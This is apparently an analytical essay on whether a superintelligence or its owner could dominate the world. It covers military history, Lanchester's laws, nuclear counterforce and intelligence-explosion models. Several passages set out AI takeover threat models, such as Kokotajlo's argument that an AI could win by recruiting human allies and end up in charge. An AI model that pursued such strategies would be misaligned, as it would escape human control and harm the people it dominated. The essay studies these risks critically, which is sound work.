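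In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American school mathematics competition. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) argues that these problems demand more raw intelligence than most engineers or business people need at work, yet the models could not do those people's jobs because they lacked knowledge of particular fields and ways to act. Developers spent two years supplying both, and the models became good at programming and hacking. Raj expects the same to happen again from a much higher starting point. He concludes that models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research, since most researchers would agree that it is less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

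His history is broadly right, and it explains how a model can win mathematics prizes and still be a mediocre assistant, which puzzles many people. But the argument assumes that tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system able to do the hardest can also do all the others. Human ability doesn't work that way, since plenty of great mathematicians would make poor ambassadors.

*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might be much less capable outside abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. It might struggle to plan a wedding, for example. This is plausible partly because developers can train a model on millions of automatically checked proofs, but not on millions of weddings or peace treaties.

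Yudkowsky draws a similar line but finds it much less comforting. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making better AI. He compares the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which isn't yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works.

"Know-how" in Wang's claim also covers a wide range of knowledge. Some of it is in manuals, which a model can read in an afternoon. But some comes from experience, as when a hostage negotiator knows that a silence has gone on too long because she has been through negotiations that went badly. If a model can acquire such judgement only by doing the job, know-how is a serious limit, because real crises are rare and can't be sped up. It is hard to see why such judgement shouldn't count as intelligence.

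### Proving a conjecture and inventing a framework

Another objection is that proving a conjecture is a different achievement from creating the ideas that make it worth proving. Riemann's great contribution was discovering that the zeros of his function govern the distribution of the primes. He did this in an eight-page paper, and set aside the proof of what we now call his hypothesis because he didn't need it for his immediate purpose. Alpöge and Claude had a precise question that someone else had posed, and a program that could check whether they had answered it. An earlier Anthropic paper on the zeros of Riemann's function lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument, but a person posed that problem too.

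The objection is weaker if the proof itself required a new framework. In a March 2026 interview quoted in *Understanding AI*, Tao said mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Root.cz describes a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves, which would be a new connection. Specialists can't judge whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics until they understand it.

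For questions of power, it may not matter much whether a system can ask good questions as well as answer them. Generals and ministers usually know what they want, such as a way to find submarines or stop a missile, and these problems are closer to conjectures to be proved than to frameworks to be invented. A system that could answer any well-posed question but never asked a good one would be a poor successor to Riemann, but it could still be used as a very dangerous weapon. It would be less dangerous without people to pose the questions.

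### Results that would change minds

People who think humans are near the limit at most practical tasks should change their minds if an AI wins several Metaculus Cups in a row against trained teams using simple tools, or if AI negotiators consistently get better terms than professionals with the same information and bargaining position. People who doubt that AI can invent frameworks would have to reconsider if mathematicians started building on a concept that a model had proposed without being asked a question.

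Wang's claim would look much weaker if models had all the tools and background knowledge they needed for a complicated job with no automatic check, such as running a hospital or a diplomatic mission, and were still worse at it than experienced people after several years. The case for superhuman quality in mathematics would be weaker if Masullo's proof turned out to be correct and easy to follow, or if someone reduced Claude's proof to a few pages of familiar ideas.

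We would learn almost nothing from a higher chess rating, because engines are already close to the highest rating possible. If AI proved another famous theorem, that would add to the evidence that it is superhuman where a computer can check the answer, but few people now dispute this. We would learn more from one well-run trial on a task that no computer can mark than from a dozen such proofs.

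## Whether better technology lets a smaller force dominate

A superintelligence might solve every military problem its owner posed and still have only a small army. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, and a company or a machine acting alone would start with far fewer fighters. Such a force could dominate everybody else only if better technology can make up for a very large difference in numbers.

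### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a smaller force has to be. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a modern derivation. Suppose R red soldiers fight G green ones, and everybody can see the enemy and aim. Each green soldier hits g reds an hour and each red soldier hits r greens, so

dR/dt = −gG

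dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves dG/dR = rR / gG, or gG dG = rR dR. Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity starts out positive, the greens can't be the only survivors, because it would then be negative. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger army fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy.

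If the reds outnumber the greens ten to one, R² is 100 times G², so the greens win only if each of them is more than 100 times as effective as a red. At exactly 100 times, the two armies wipe each other out. At 200 times, about 71 per cent of the greens survive. People would at first outnumber Karnofsky's army of AI copies by at least ten to one, so the copies would need a similar advantage to win if each operated one weapon and every person fought back.

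Lanchester's linear law is much kinder to a small force. It applies when soldiers can't aim, as when artillery fires at random into a wood. A shell is more likely to hit somebody if more people are hiding there, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dR/dt = −gRG

dG/dt = −rRG

Here rR − gG stays constant, and a force outnumbered ten to one needs only a tenfold advantage.

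Good tactics can reduce the advantage in weapons that a small army needs, even when everyone can aim. MacKay shows that if the smaller army can split its enemy into ten equal groups and fight them one at a time, the advantage it needs falls from a hundredfold to tenfold. Better strategy could therefore help as much as a tenfold improvement in weapons. He also suggests that when a small, very well-armed force finds targets everywhere and most of its enemies can't use their weapons against it, the early stages of the battle may follow the linear law even though both sides are aiming.

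### How well the laws fit real battles

Neither law has a good record of fitting battle data. Researchers test them with R², a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that explains none of the variation. The most impressive result is the square law's score of 0.99 on American records of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, from an analysis cited in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025). But the linear law scored 0.90, and a third law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.94. Because these laws contradict one another, high scores for all three are weak evidence for any of them.

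The laws do much worse on the battle of Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews several attempts. When researchers counted only the soldiers fighting each day, the linear law scored 0.62 and the square law 0.29. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) included tanks and artillery and got about 0.1 for every law. Another team split the battle into four phases, such as attack and withdrawal, which raised the scores to around 0.8. But a model that used the average losses in each phase did equally well, so the equations did not improve the fit.

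Pincombe and colleagues also found that for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers present, although both of Lanchester's laws assume that more soldiers means more shooting.

*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concludes that neither law fits that campaign. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine consecutive tests, all using the institute's data, that failed to establish the square law. MacKay finds the poor fit unsurprising because the model assumes constant, tactically blind slaughter, in which hardly anyone could keep accurate records. The battles with good records are more likely to have been a series of small engagements. The square law is a useful warning that a small force may need an enormous advantage, but the evidence doesn't support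 using it to calculate how large that advantage must be.

### Mexico and Peru

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, had used the same history in an essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. By his figures, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards when he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, and the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. If the Spaniards had fought alone and the square law had held, each Spaniard would have needed to be worth at least 6,400 Aztecs.

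The Spaniards had steel armour, horses, guns and 13 boats, but they also had between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Spaniards therefore made up only about 1 per cent of the attacking army, and the two sides may have been roughly equal in number.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting, killed thousands of his attendants and took him hostage. The large Inca army camped nearby did not attack while Atahualpa was a prisoner. The empire had just been through a civil war, and peoples who resented Inca rule soon joined the Spaniards. Lanchester's equations do not apply here, because most of the Inca army never fought.

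Kokotajlo argues that someone could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. He thinks the conquistadors succeeded because they had moderately better technology and greater diplomatic and strategic cunning, which came from experience of earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. An AI might likewise need only somewhat better technology and judgement than its opponents, if it could persuade some people to fight the others.

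The historian Matthew Restall gives the Spaniards much less credit. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he argues that native allies so outnumbered the conquistadors that the conquest was in many ways a civil war. He accepts that weapons mattered but, according to a SuperSummary study guide, calls the idea that they explain everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth".

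Both men agree that allies were essential and disagree mainly about who was using whom. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall thinks the Aztec ruler Montezuma was a canny strategist who tried to use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule. Tlaxcala, the city-state that gave Cortés his most important allies, had resisted the Aztecs for decades and hoped to be rid of them. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) why the Tlaxcaltecs misjudged the result. Native empires took tribute from the cities they defeated but let them run their own affairs. Spain wanted direct control, which the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect.

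Kokotajlo can accept all of this, since the allies had sensible aims of their own and still ended up under Spanish rule. He suggests a similar danger with AI, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. But Carballo attributes Spanish rule over the allies to a misunderstanding between two political traditions, not to superior Spanish cunning, and people who have read about Tlaxcala may be harder to fool.

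Historians also disagree about how much disease mattered. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook feature on why Cortés won, calls European viruses at least as significant as military technology. Smallpox and measles weakened the Aztecs during the war, while most Spaniards were immune. When readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease, he replied that even a 90 per cent loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas much stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. Under the square law, an army that lost 90 per cent of its soldiers would lose 99 per cent of its strength. However, the native population took several decades and many epidemics to fall by 90 per cent, and smallpox also killed Cortés's allies.

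In Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. Immunity to disease gave Europeans no advantage there. However, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military advantage over Asian states before the Industrial Revolution, and that they could dominate the seas largely because those states cared more about land. His *Myths of military revolution* attributes early European expansion to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful local rulers. If he is right, Albuquerque's ports are poor evidence that a small force can conquer a continent.

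Kaveh Yazdani, reviewing *Empires of the Weak*, thinks Sharman goes too far and points to British wars in southern India in the late eighteenth century, where naval supremacy and better finances made a real difference. Kokotajlo has since read several histories of the conquests and says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

### The First Opium War

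Industry had given Britain a clear technological lead by the time it fought China in 1839–42. Its iron steamship *Nemesis* could carry heavy guns up shallow rivers and tow sailing ships against the wind and current. Many Chinese soldiers had matchlock muskets, which European armies had given up more than a century earlier.

Britain had roughly 12,000 soldiers in China by 1842, many of them Indian. The Qing dynasty had about 800,000, but most of them lived in small, scattered garrisons and spent much of their time on police work. Steamships let the British choose where to fight. When they attacked Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, they had more men than the defenders, although Qing forces overall outnumbered them by more than sixty to one. In effect, the British did what MacKay's greens do when they fight the reds one group at a time.

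The capture of Zhenjiang threatened Beijing's grain supply, and China soon gave in. It ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars. The Qing dynasty still ruled China until 1912. Britain had fought for trade and compensation, and even those aims divided its parliament, where the government survived a vote over the war by only nine.

Historians disagree about why China lost the First Opium War so badly. Tonio Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age*, stresses British advances in gunnery during a long peace that gave China little reason to improve its weapons. Mao Haijian, in *The Qing Empire and the Opium War*, puts more weight on poor organisation and on officials who sent the emperor false reports of victories. The emperor might have done better with the same guns if those reports had been accurate, though he would probably still have lost at sea.

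### The Gulf War of 1991

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait after almost six weeks of bombing and 100 hours of fighting on the ground. The war is useful evidence because the losses were so one-sided. About 240 of the coalition's roughly 795,000 troops died, or fewer than one in 3,000, while Iraq lost thousands of soldiers and most of its tanks in the area. But given the coalition's size, the war is not an example of a small army beating a large one.

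In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that the coalition's technology could not have kept its losses so low in the 1991 Gulf War without Iraqi mistakes. American tank crews had thermal sights that let them see through darkness and blowing sand, and their guns outranged the Iraqis'. But Biddle pointed out that earlier armies with large technological advantages had suffered much heavier losses.

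One of Biddle's main pieces of evidence was the battle of 73 Easting, in which a few American cavalry troops destroyed much of an Iraqi armoured brigade. The Iraqis had piled loose sand in front of their tanks, which revealed their positions and didn't stop shells. They had also posted too few lookouts, so the attack surprised many crews. In Biddle's computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis corrected their mistakes, and also if the Americans lost their technical advantages. He concluded that better technology helps far more against an unskilled enemy than against a skilled one.

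Other analysts, including Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, objected that he had given too little credit to the bombing and relied too much on simulations of a single battle. This is a fair criticism of how broadly his theory applies, but it doesn't weaken the narrower point that Iraqi mistakes made the defeat much worse.

Biddle's theory implies that a superintelligence that was good at finding or causing its enemy's mistakes would get much more out of the same weapons. It also implies that the weaker side can help protect itself by digging in properly and posting lookouts, which an army can do without advanced technology.

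### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs: 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures it later declassified. In those years each bomb took a team of dozens about two days to assemble, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers reported on a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently won a war against Germany in which around 27 million of its people died.

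The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home. It could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union but could not have occupied it, so its advantage was much less decisive than one would expect from its nuclear monopoly.

Historians differ over how important these shortages were. David Alan Rosenberg has documented how unprepared the United States was for atomic war, while Nina Tannenwald stresses a growing moral reluctance to use the bomb. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, notes that the only use of atomic bombs in war came while one country had a monopoly, and says restraint took hold only after others had acquired them. But the United States used none in the four years between Japan's surrender and the first Soviet test, so a monopoly doesn't always lead to use. We don't know whether it would have shown the same restraint with 5,000 bombs in 1946.

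### Winning a war and ruling afterwards

Only the Spanish conquests gave the winner lasting control over the people it had defeated:

| Case | Help from local people | Disease | What held the winner back | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru | Very large native armies | Killed huge numbers of native people and few Spaniards | Distance from Spain | Nearly three centuries of Spanish rule |
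| First Opium War | Pilots and suppliers | Killed more British soldiers than the fighting did | Limited aims | Hong Kong and trading rights |
| Gulf War | Arab governments in the coalition | Not important | A mandate to free Kuwait, not to conquer Iraq | Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003 |
| US nuclear monopoly | Allied governments in western Europe | Not important | Few bombs, a small army, moral and political reluctance | None over the Soviet Union |

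Even in Peru, the Spanish gained control slowly. Relatives of earlier Inca rulers held out in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

Four cases can't prove a rule, but the difference between the Spanish conquests and the others makes sense. A government needs people to collect taxes, keep order and report on plots. Advanced weapons do little to supply these people, but the Spaniards found many of them among their allies and among local nobles who kept some of their privileges.

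When the United States returned to Iraq in 2003, it took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent more than eight years fighting insurgents. Sharman sees a much older pattern, in which European powers won most of their battles but lost most of their wars. Yazdani replies that modern defeats of this kind often reflect political decisions, since the United States could destroy any country it chose. Both can be right, because a conqueror who wants to rule people can't destroy them, while one who doesn't care whether they live has fewer reasons to stop.

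An American army manual from 2006 suggested about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents of an occupied area. At that rate, occupying a country of 90 million people would take 1.8 million soldiers or police, and occupying the whole world outside the United States would take about 160 million, far more than any army has ever had. If AI could watch people through their phones and cameras, and robots could make arrests, a ruler might need far fewer human occupiers. Technology would then have made it possible both to win the war and to control the population afterward, which it did not do in any of the four cases.

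### What would have to fail for deterrence to fail

None of the defeated states in these cases could retaliate against the winner's homeland with nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that deterrence works by convincing an adversary that the penalties for acting would outweigh the benefits, or that success would demand too much or is too uncertain. They say deterrence has made it difficult for states to fully impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals.

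A state that wanted to escape this limit would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes the targets as nearly all of the rival's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. They pose different problems:

- Silos don't move, and rivals usually know where they are. An attacker has to destroy them before the missiles leave.
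- Mobile launchers drive between hiding places, so an attacker has to know where all of them are at the same moment.
- Submarines can spend months under water, and a single one may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

An attacker might instead try to stop the rival's leaders from giving the order to fire. States prepare for this too. Every British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so cutting communications with London wouldn't necessarily prevent retaliation.

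A first strike could destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear warheads and still end in disaster for the attacker. If the rival had 1,000 warheads and the strike destroyed 99 per cent of them, ten would be left. If missile defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, one warhead would get through on average, and the attacker would have about a 65 per cent chance of losing at least one city. In practice, the surviving warheads would probably come in groups, since an attacker that missed one submarine would miss every warhead on board. A desperate leader might accept such odds, but they fall far short of the advantage, decisive even against nuclear deterrents, that Aschenbrenner claims superintelligence would give.

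A state that wanted to dominate the world would have to disarm more than one rival. Pimpale says a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disarm every other nuclear power at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Any of today's nine nuclear states would have to disarm eight others. If it had a 90 per cent chance of disarming each one, and the chances were independent, its chance of disarming all eight would be only 43 per cent.

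### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

Experts disagree about whether AI could make such a strike reliable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let one state disarm another without inviting devastating retaliation, which no nuclear power has been able to do for decades. His argument relies on AI speeding up research and helping a state design and build the necessary forces, not on AI locating submarines by reasoning alone.

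*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, similarly argues that nuclear weapons would give states that fall behind some time to make their forces harder to destroy, but that they couldn't do this fast enough without comparable AI. However, a state can build more launchers, move them more often or add decoys without advanced AI. The harder task is knowing which of these measures still work against sensors it has never seen.

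RAND described locating and targeting every enemy launcher as extremely challenging, according to Government Executive (2018). It also warned that a tracking system could be dangerous if rivals merely believed it worked, and that one that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that fully worked. A government that fears losing its missiles may prepare to launch them at the first warning, or let more officers fire them without permission. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. Sensors and AI have improved a great deal in the eight years since RAND's report, but false confidence remains a problem because no state can safely test a disarming strike on a real enemy.

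*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers by specialists in AI and security. The contributors debate whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. A change in the nuclear balance could make it easier for a single leader to disarm everyone, but if many governments and groups gained powerful new weapons, that could become harder, although the world would be less safe.

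Past experience suggests that a state may come close to being able to disarm a rival without attempting it. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green have argued that the United States was much better at tracking Soviet missile submarines and mobile launchers during the Cold War than most people thought, yet it never attacked. Perhaps it doubted that it could find all of them, or perhaps it wouldn't have attacked even if it could have.

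A rival can also lose without anyone disarming it. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, which were useless against a failing economy and republics that wanted to leave. A leader in AI might hope to repeat this by becoming so rich that a rival's people or allies deserted it. The rival could threaten to use nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, but the same threat would be much less credible against a trade deal.

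### A gap larger than any in the record

Kokotajlo anticipates the complaint that he picked unusually successful conquerors. He replies that three such successes in about thirty years, all by people from one small corner of Europe, can't be a coincidence. But a fair estimate of how often better-armed forces win would also count their failures. A Zulu army armed mainly with spears destroyed a British force at Isandlwana in 1879, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Italy had the stronger industry, but Ethiopia had bought modern rifles and fielded a much larger army.

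Ethiopia could buy rifles because people had made them to sell, but it is less clear that anyone would sell a country the means to resist a superintelligence. Sharman argues that when gaps in military technology did appear, the weaker side usually closed them quickly, and that it often did better by changing its tactics than by copying Europeans. Both responses require time and an understanding of the opponent, and the weaker side might have neither against a system that changed its methods every week.

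The historical cases suggest that a small force can sometimes dominate without overwhelming technology, because it may find allies or catch an enemy unprepared. Even a winner with far better technology may fail to gain control if it lacks enough weapons, officials to govern or the will to continue. A superintelligence with enough robots could weaken all of these limits, but no historical winner had machines that could replace its soldiers, allies and officials all at once.

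The cases are least informative about a war with a nuclear power. The Aztecs couldn't have burned Seville, and the Qing navy couldn't have shelled London. Even in 1948 the Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy an American city. No state has ever disarmed a rival that could have destroyed its cities, so we can't learn from history whether a large enough lead in technology would make that possible.

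## Whether a lead would last long enough to be used

The first company or state to build a superintelligence could exploit its position only until someone else caught up. To dominate, it would need a large gap in capability and enough time to use it, for example to build weapons or disarm a rival. People usually measure leads in months, but how large a gap in capability those months represent depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

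### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is four months ahead. If capability doubles at a steady rate, a lead of L months with a doubling time of d months gives

ratio = 2^(L/d)

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled roughly every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At that rate, if a developer stays four months ahead of its rival, its models will always be able to complete tasks about twice as long.

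Now suppose that growth itself speeds up, so that capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. If the leader has x months left before T, its rival has x + L months left, so

ratio = (x + L) / x = 1 + L/x

| Time the leader has left before T | Ratio with steady doubling | Ratio with growth as 1/(T − t) |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 2 | 1.3 |
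| One month | 2 | 5 |
| One week, at four weeks to the month | 2 | 17 |

A year before T, the leader has a smaller advantage on the accelerating curve than on the steady one. Someone who measured the gap then might reasonably conclude that a four-month lead hardly mattered.

No real capability becomes infinite, so the curve has to flatten before T. A rival on the same path reaches the ceiling four months after the leader. Rapid growth can therefore make a lead much more valuable without making it last longer.

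These ratios also depend on the scale we choose. Chess engines, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). A system that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily have twice the chance of winning a war.

### How short each round of improvement can get

Good's intelligence explosion happens in rounds, with each system helping to build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and argues that most models of the explosion neglect it.

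He explains its importance with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time.

If every round of improvement took at least a week, only about 200 could fit into four years, and capability would still be finite at the end. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Larger improvements in each round cannot replace this condition, though they can still make growth faster than any exponential.

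Ord doubts that generation times could get near zero. Designing a successor to today's best chipmaking machines might take decades, and a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model underneath stayed the same. He thinks it quite plausible that progress would accelerate while generations got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off, possibly well below the highest intelligence possible.

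If each round of improvement takes four months and makes an AI 20 per cent better, a company four months ahead is one round ahead, so its AI is 1.2 times as good as its rival's. If each round takes a week, the same four-month lead is about 16 rounds, and the company's AI is about 18 times as good.

Training is the main obstacle to one-week rounds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a large training run can take three months or more. A developer might avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but they say it is unclear how far this could go.

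### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The public data fit steady exponential growth better than growth towards a date T. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before, but there is no clear sign of a further speed-up. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

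How companies do research has changed much faster. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if AI did that 26 per cent instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times, assuming the work had previously taken 26 per cent of the time.

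Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or hardware. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from Epoch AI's data. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on Epoch AI's index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

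Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers' estimate is probably too high.

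Recent gains could be larger than this average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the later gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably rising, and cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

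The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9, based on three areas of AI research. If we put those numbers into Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 per cent. The estimate of 9 per cent is inside that range, so we can't confidently say the feedback is still too weak.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also calculate how much progress might speed up after AI took over all AI research. If the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Once the leader had spent four months at that pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's rate. At one doubling every four months, that is ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000.

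### What could stop the acceleration

Much depends on how much computing the experiments need. If researchers can learn what works from small models, a larger AI workforce could test many more ideas on the same hardware. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the added AI workers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion in the second case, but nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

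AI may also find the easy improvements and then get stuck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots picking low-hanging fruit. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took them about 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions, though each could spend up to $10,000. The test was hard because they started from code that people had already improved many times, but they would have to do similar work in an intelligence explosion.

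Amdahl's law applies to the training process too. If AI made one part of it far better but couldn't improve the rest, progress would speed up for a while and then slow. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

They also think acceleration is more likely in tasks that software can check, such as mathematics and programming, than in AI's abilities generally. A leader might then become far better than its rivals at finding flaws in their computer networks, but only slightly better at running a shipyard or a military occupation.

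Acceleration might also help the whole industry without helping the leader pull away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that shared improvements can make their collective progress self-amplifying, even if none could sustain it alone. For example, if two companies each get 0.6 further improvements from every improvement they make and 0.6 from every one the other makes, each improvement leads to 1.2 more across the two companies, which is above the threshold of 1 for self-amplifying progress. A company that cut itself off to protect its secrets would fall back to 0.6.

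### How fast others catch up

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If capability doubles every four months, a seven-month lead means being about 3.4 times as capable. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the best models overall. The two estimates are compatible because American companies such as Meta had also published strong open-weight models.

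Competitors can copy a leader quickly even when it keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Public access to o1 helped, because it showed that the approach worked.

A leader that kept its best model to itself would be harder to imitate. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, so outsiders might not notice that AI had taken over much of the companies' research. Estimates of the lead based on released models could therefore be far too high or too low, because both the leader and its rivals may have better models they haven't released.

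Theft could quickly eliminate a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In the earlier example, a spy who copied the parameters of the leader's model a month before T would erase the leader's fivefold advantage in AI quality.

A country that stole the leader's model would still need hardware, and if it had much less than the leader, it would probably fall behind again. If progress were very fast, the country might have to steal a new model every few weeks, and each theft would risk discovery. Espionage seems more likely to help a well-equipped rival stay close to the leader than to turn a poor country into a contender.

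### From designs to weapons

A leader can use a better hacking system the day testing ends. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one area where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Most other weapons have to be made in a factory, and building a factory can take far longer than four months.

Design may be only a small part of the work, as it was in the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bombs, accounted for only about 4 per cent of the project's cost. More than 80 per cent went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. If a superintelligence had supplied a perfect design in 1942, the United States would still have needed those plants. The superintelligence might have helped more by finding a quicker way to enrich uranium.

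Even familiar products take time to manufacture in large numbers. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached its target of about one aircraft an hour only in 1944, although Ford was already among the best mass producers in the world and another company had designed the bomber. A superintelligence could have prevented many of Ford's mistakes, but it couldn't have made concrete set or trained thousands of new workers overnight.

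At the growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated for an automated economy, a four-month lead would give a much smaller advantage in physical production than the factor of 1,000 it gave in AI. If robots double in number every six months, the leader would have about 1.6 times as many as its rival. If automated factories double every two and a half years, it would have only about 1.1 times as many, so the lead could give almost no advantage in making steel.

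A leader might get around this by redesigning weapons so that existing car or phone factories could make them, or by finding a weapon that needs very little manufacturing, such as an engineered virus. It might also start building general-purpose factories long before it knew what they would make, but a rival could see the construction by satellite and would have time to respond.

### Whether one country could outgrow everyone else

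A country might become dominant without attacking anybody, by growing much faster than the others. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that this could happen if growth rates kept rising after AI replaced human labour. A country that is one year ahead keeps the same proportional advantage under steady exponential growth, but if growth rates keep rising, its share of the world economy rises too, even if everyone else follows the same path a year later.

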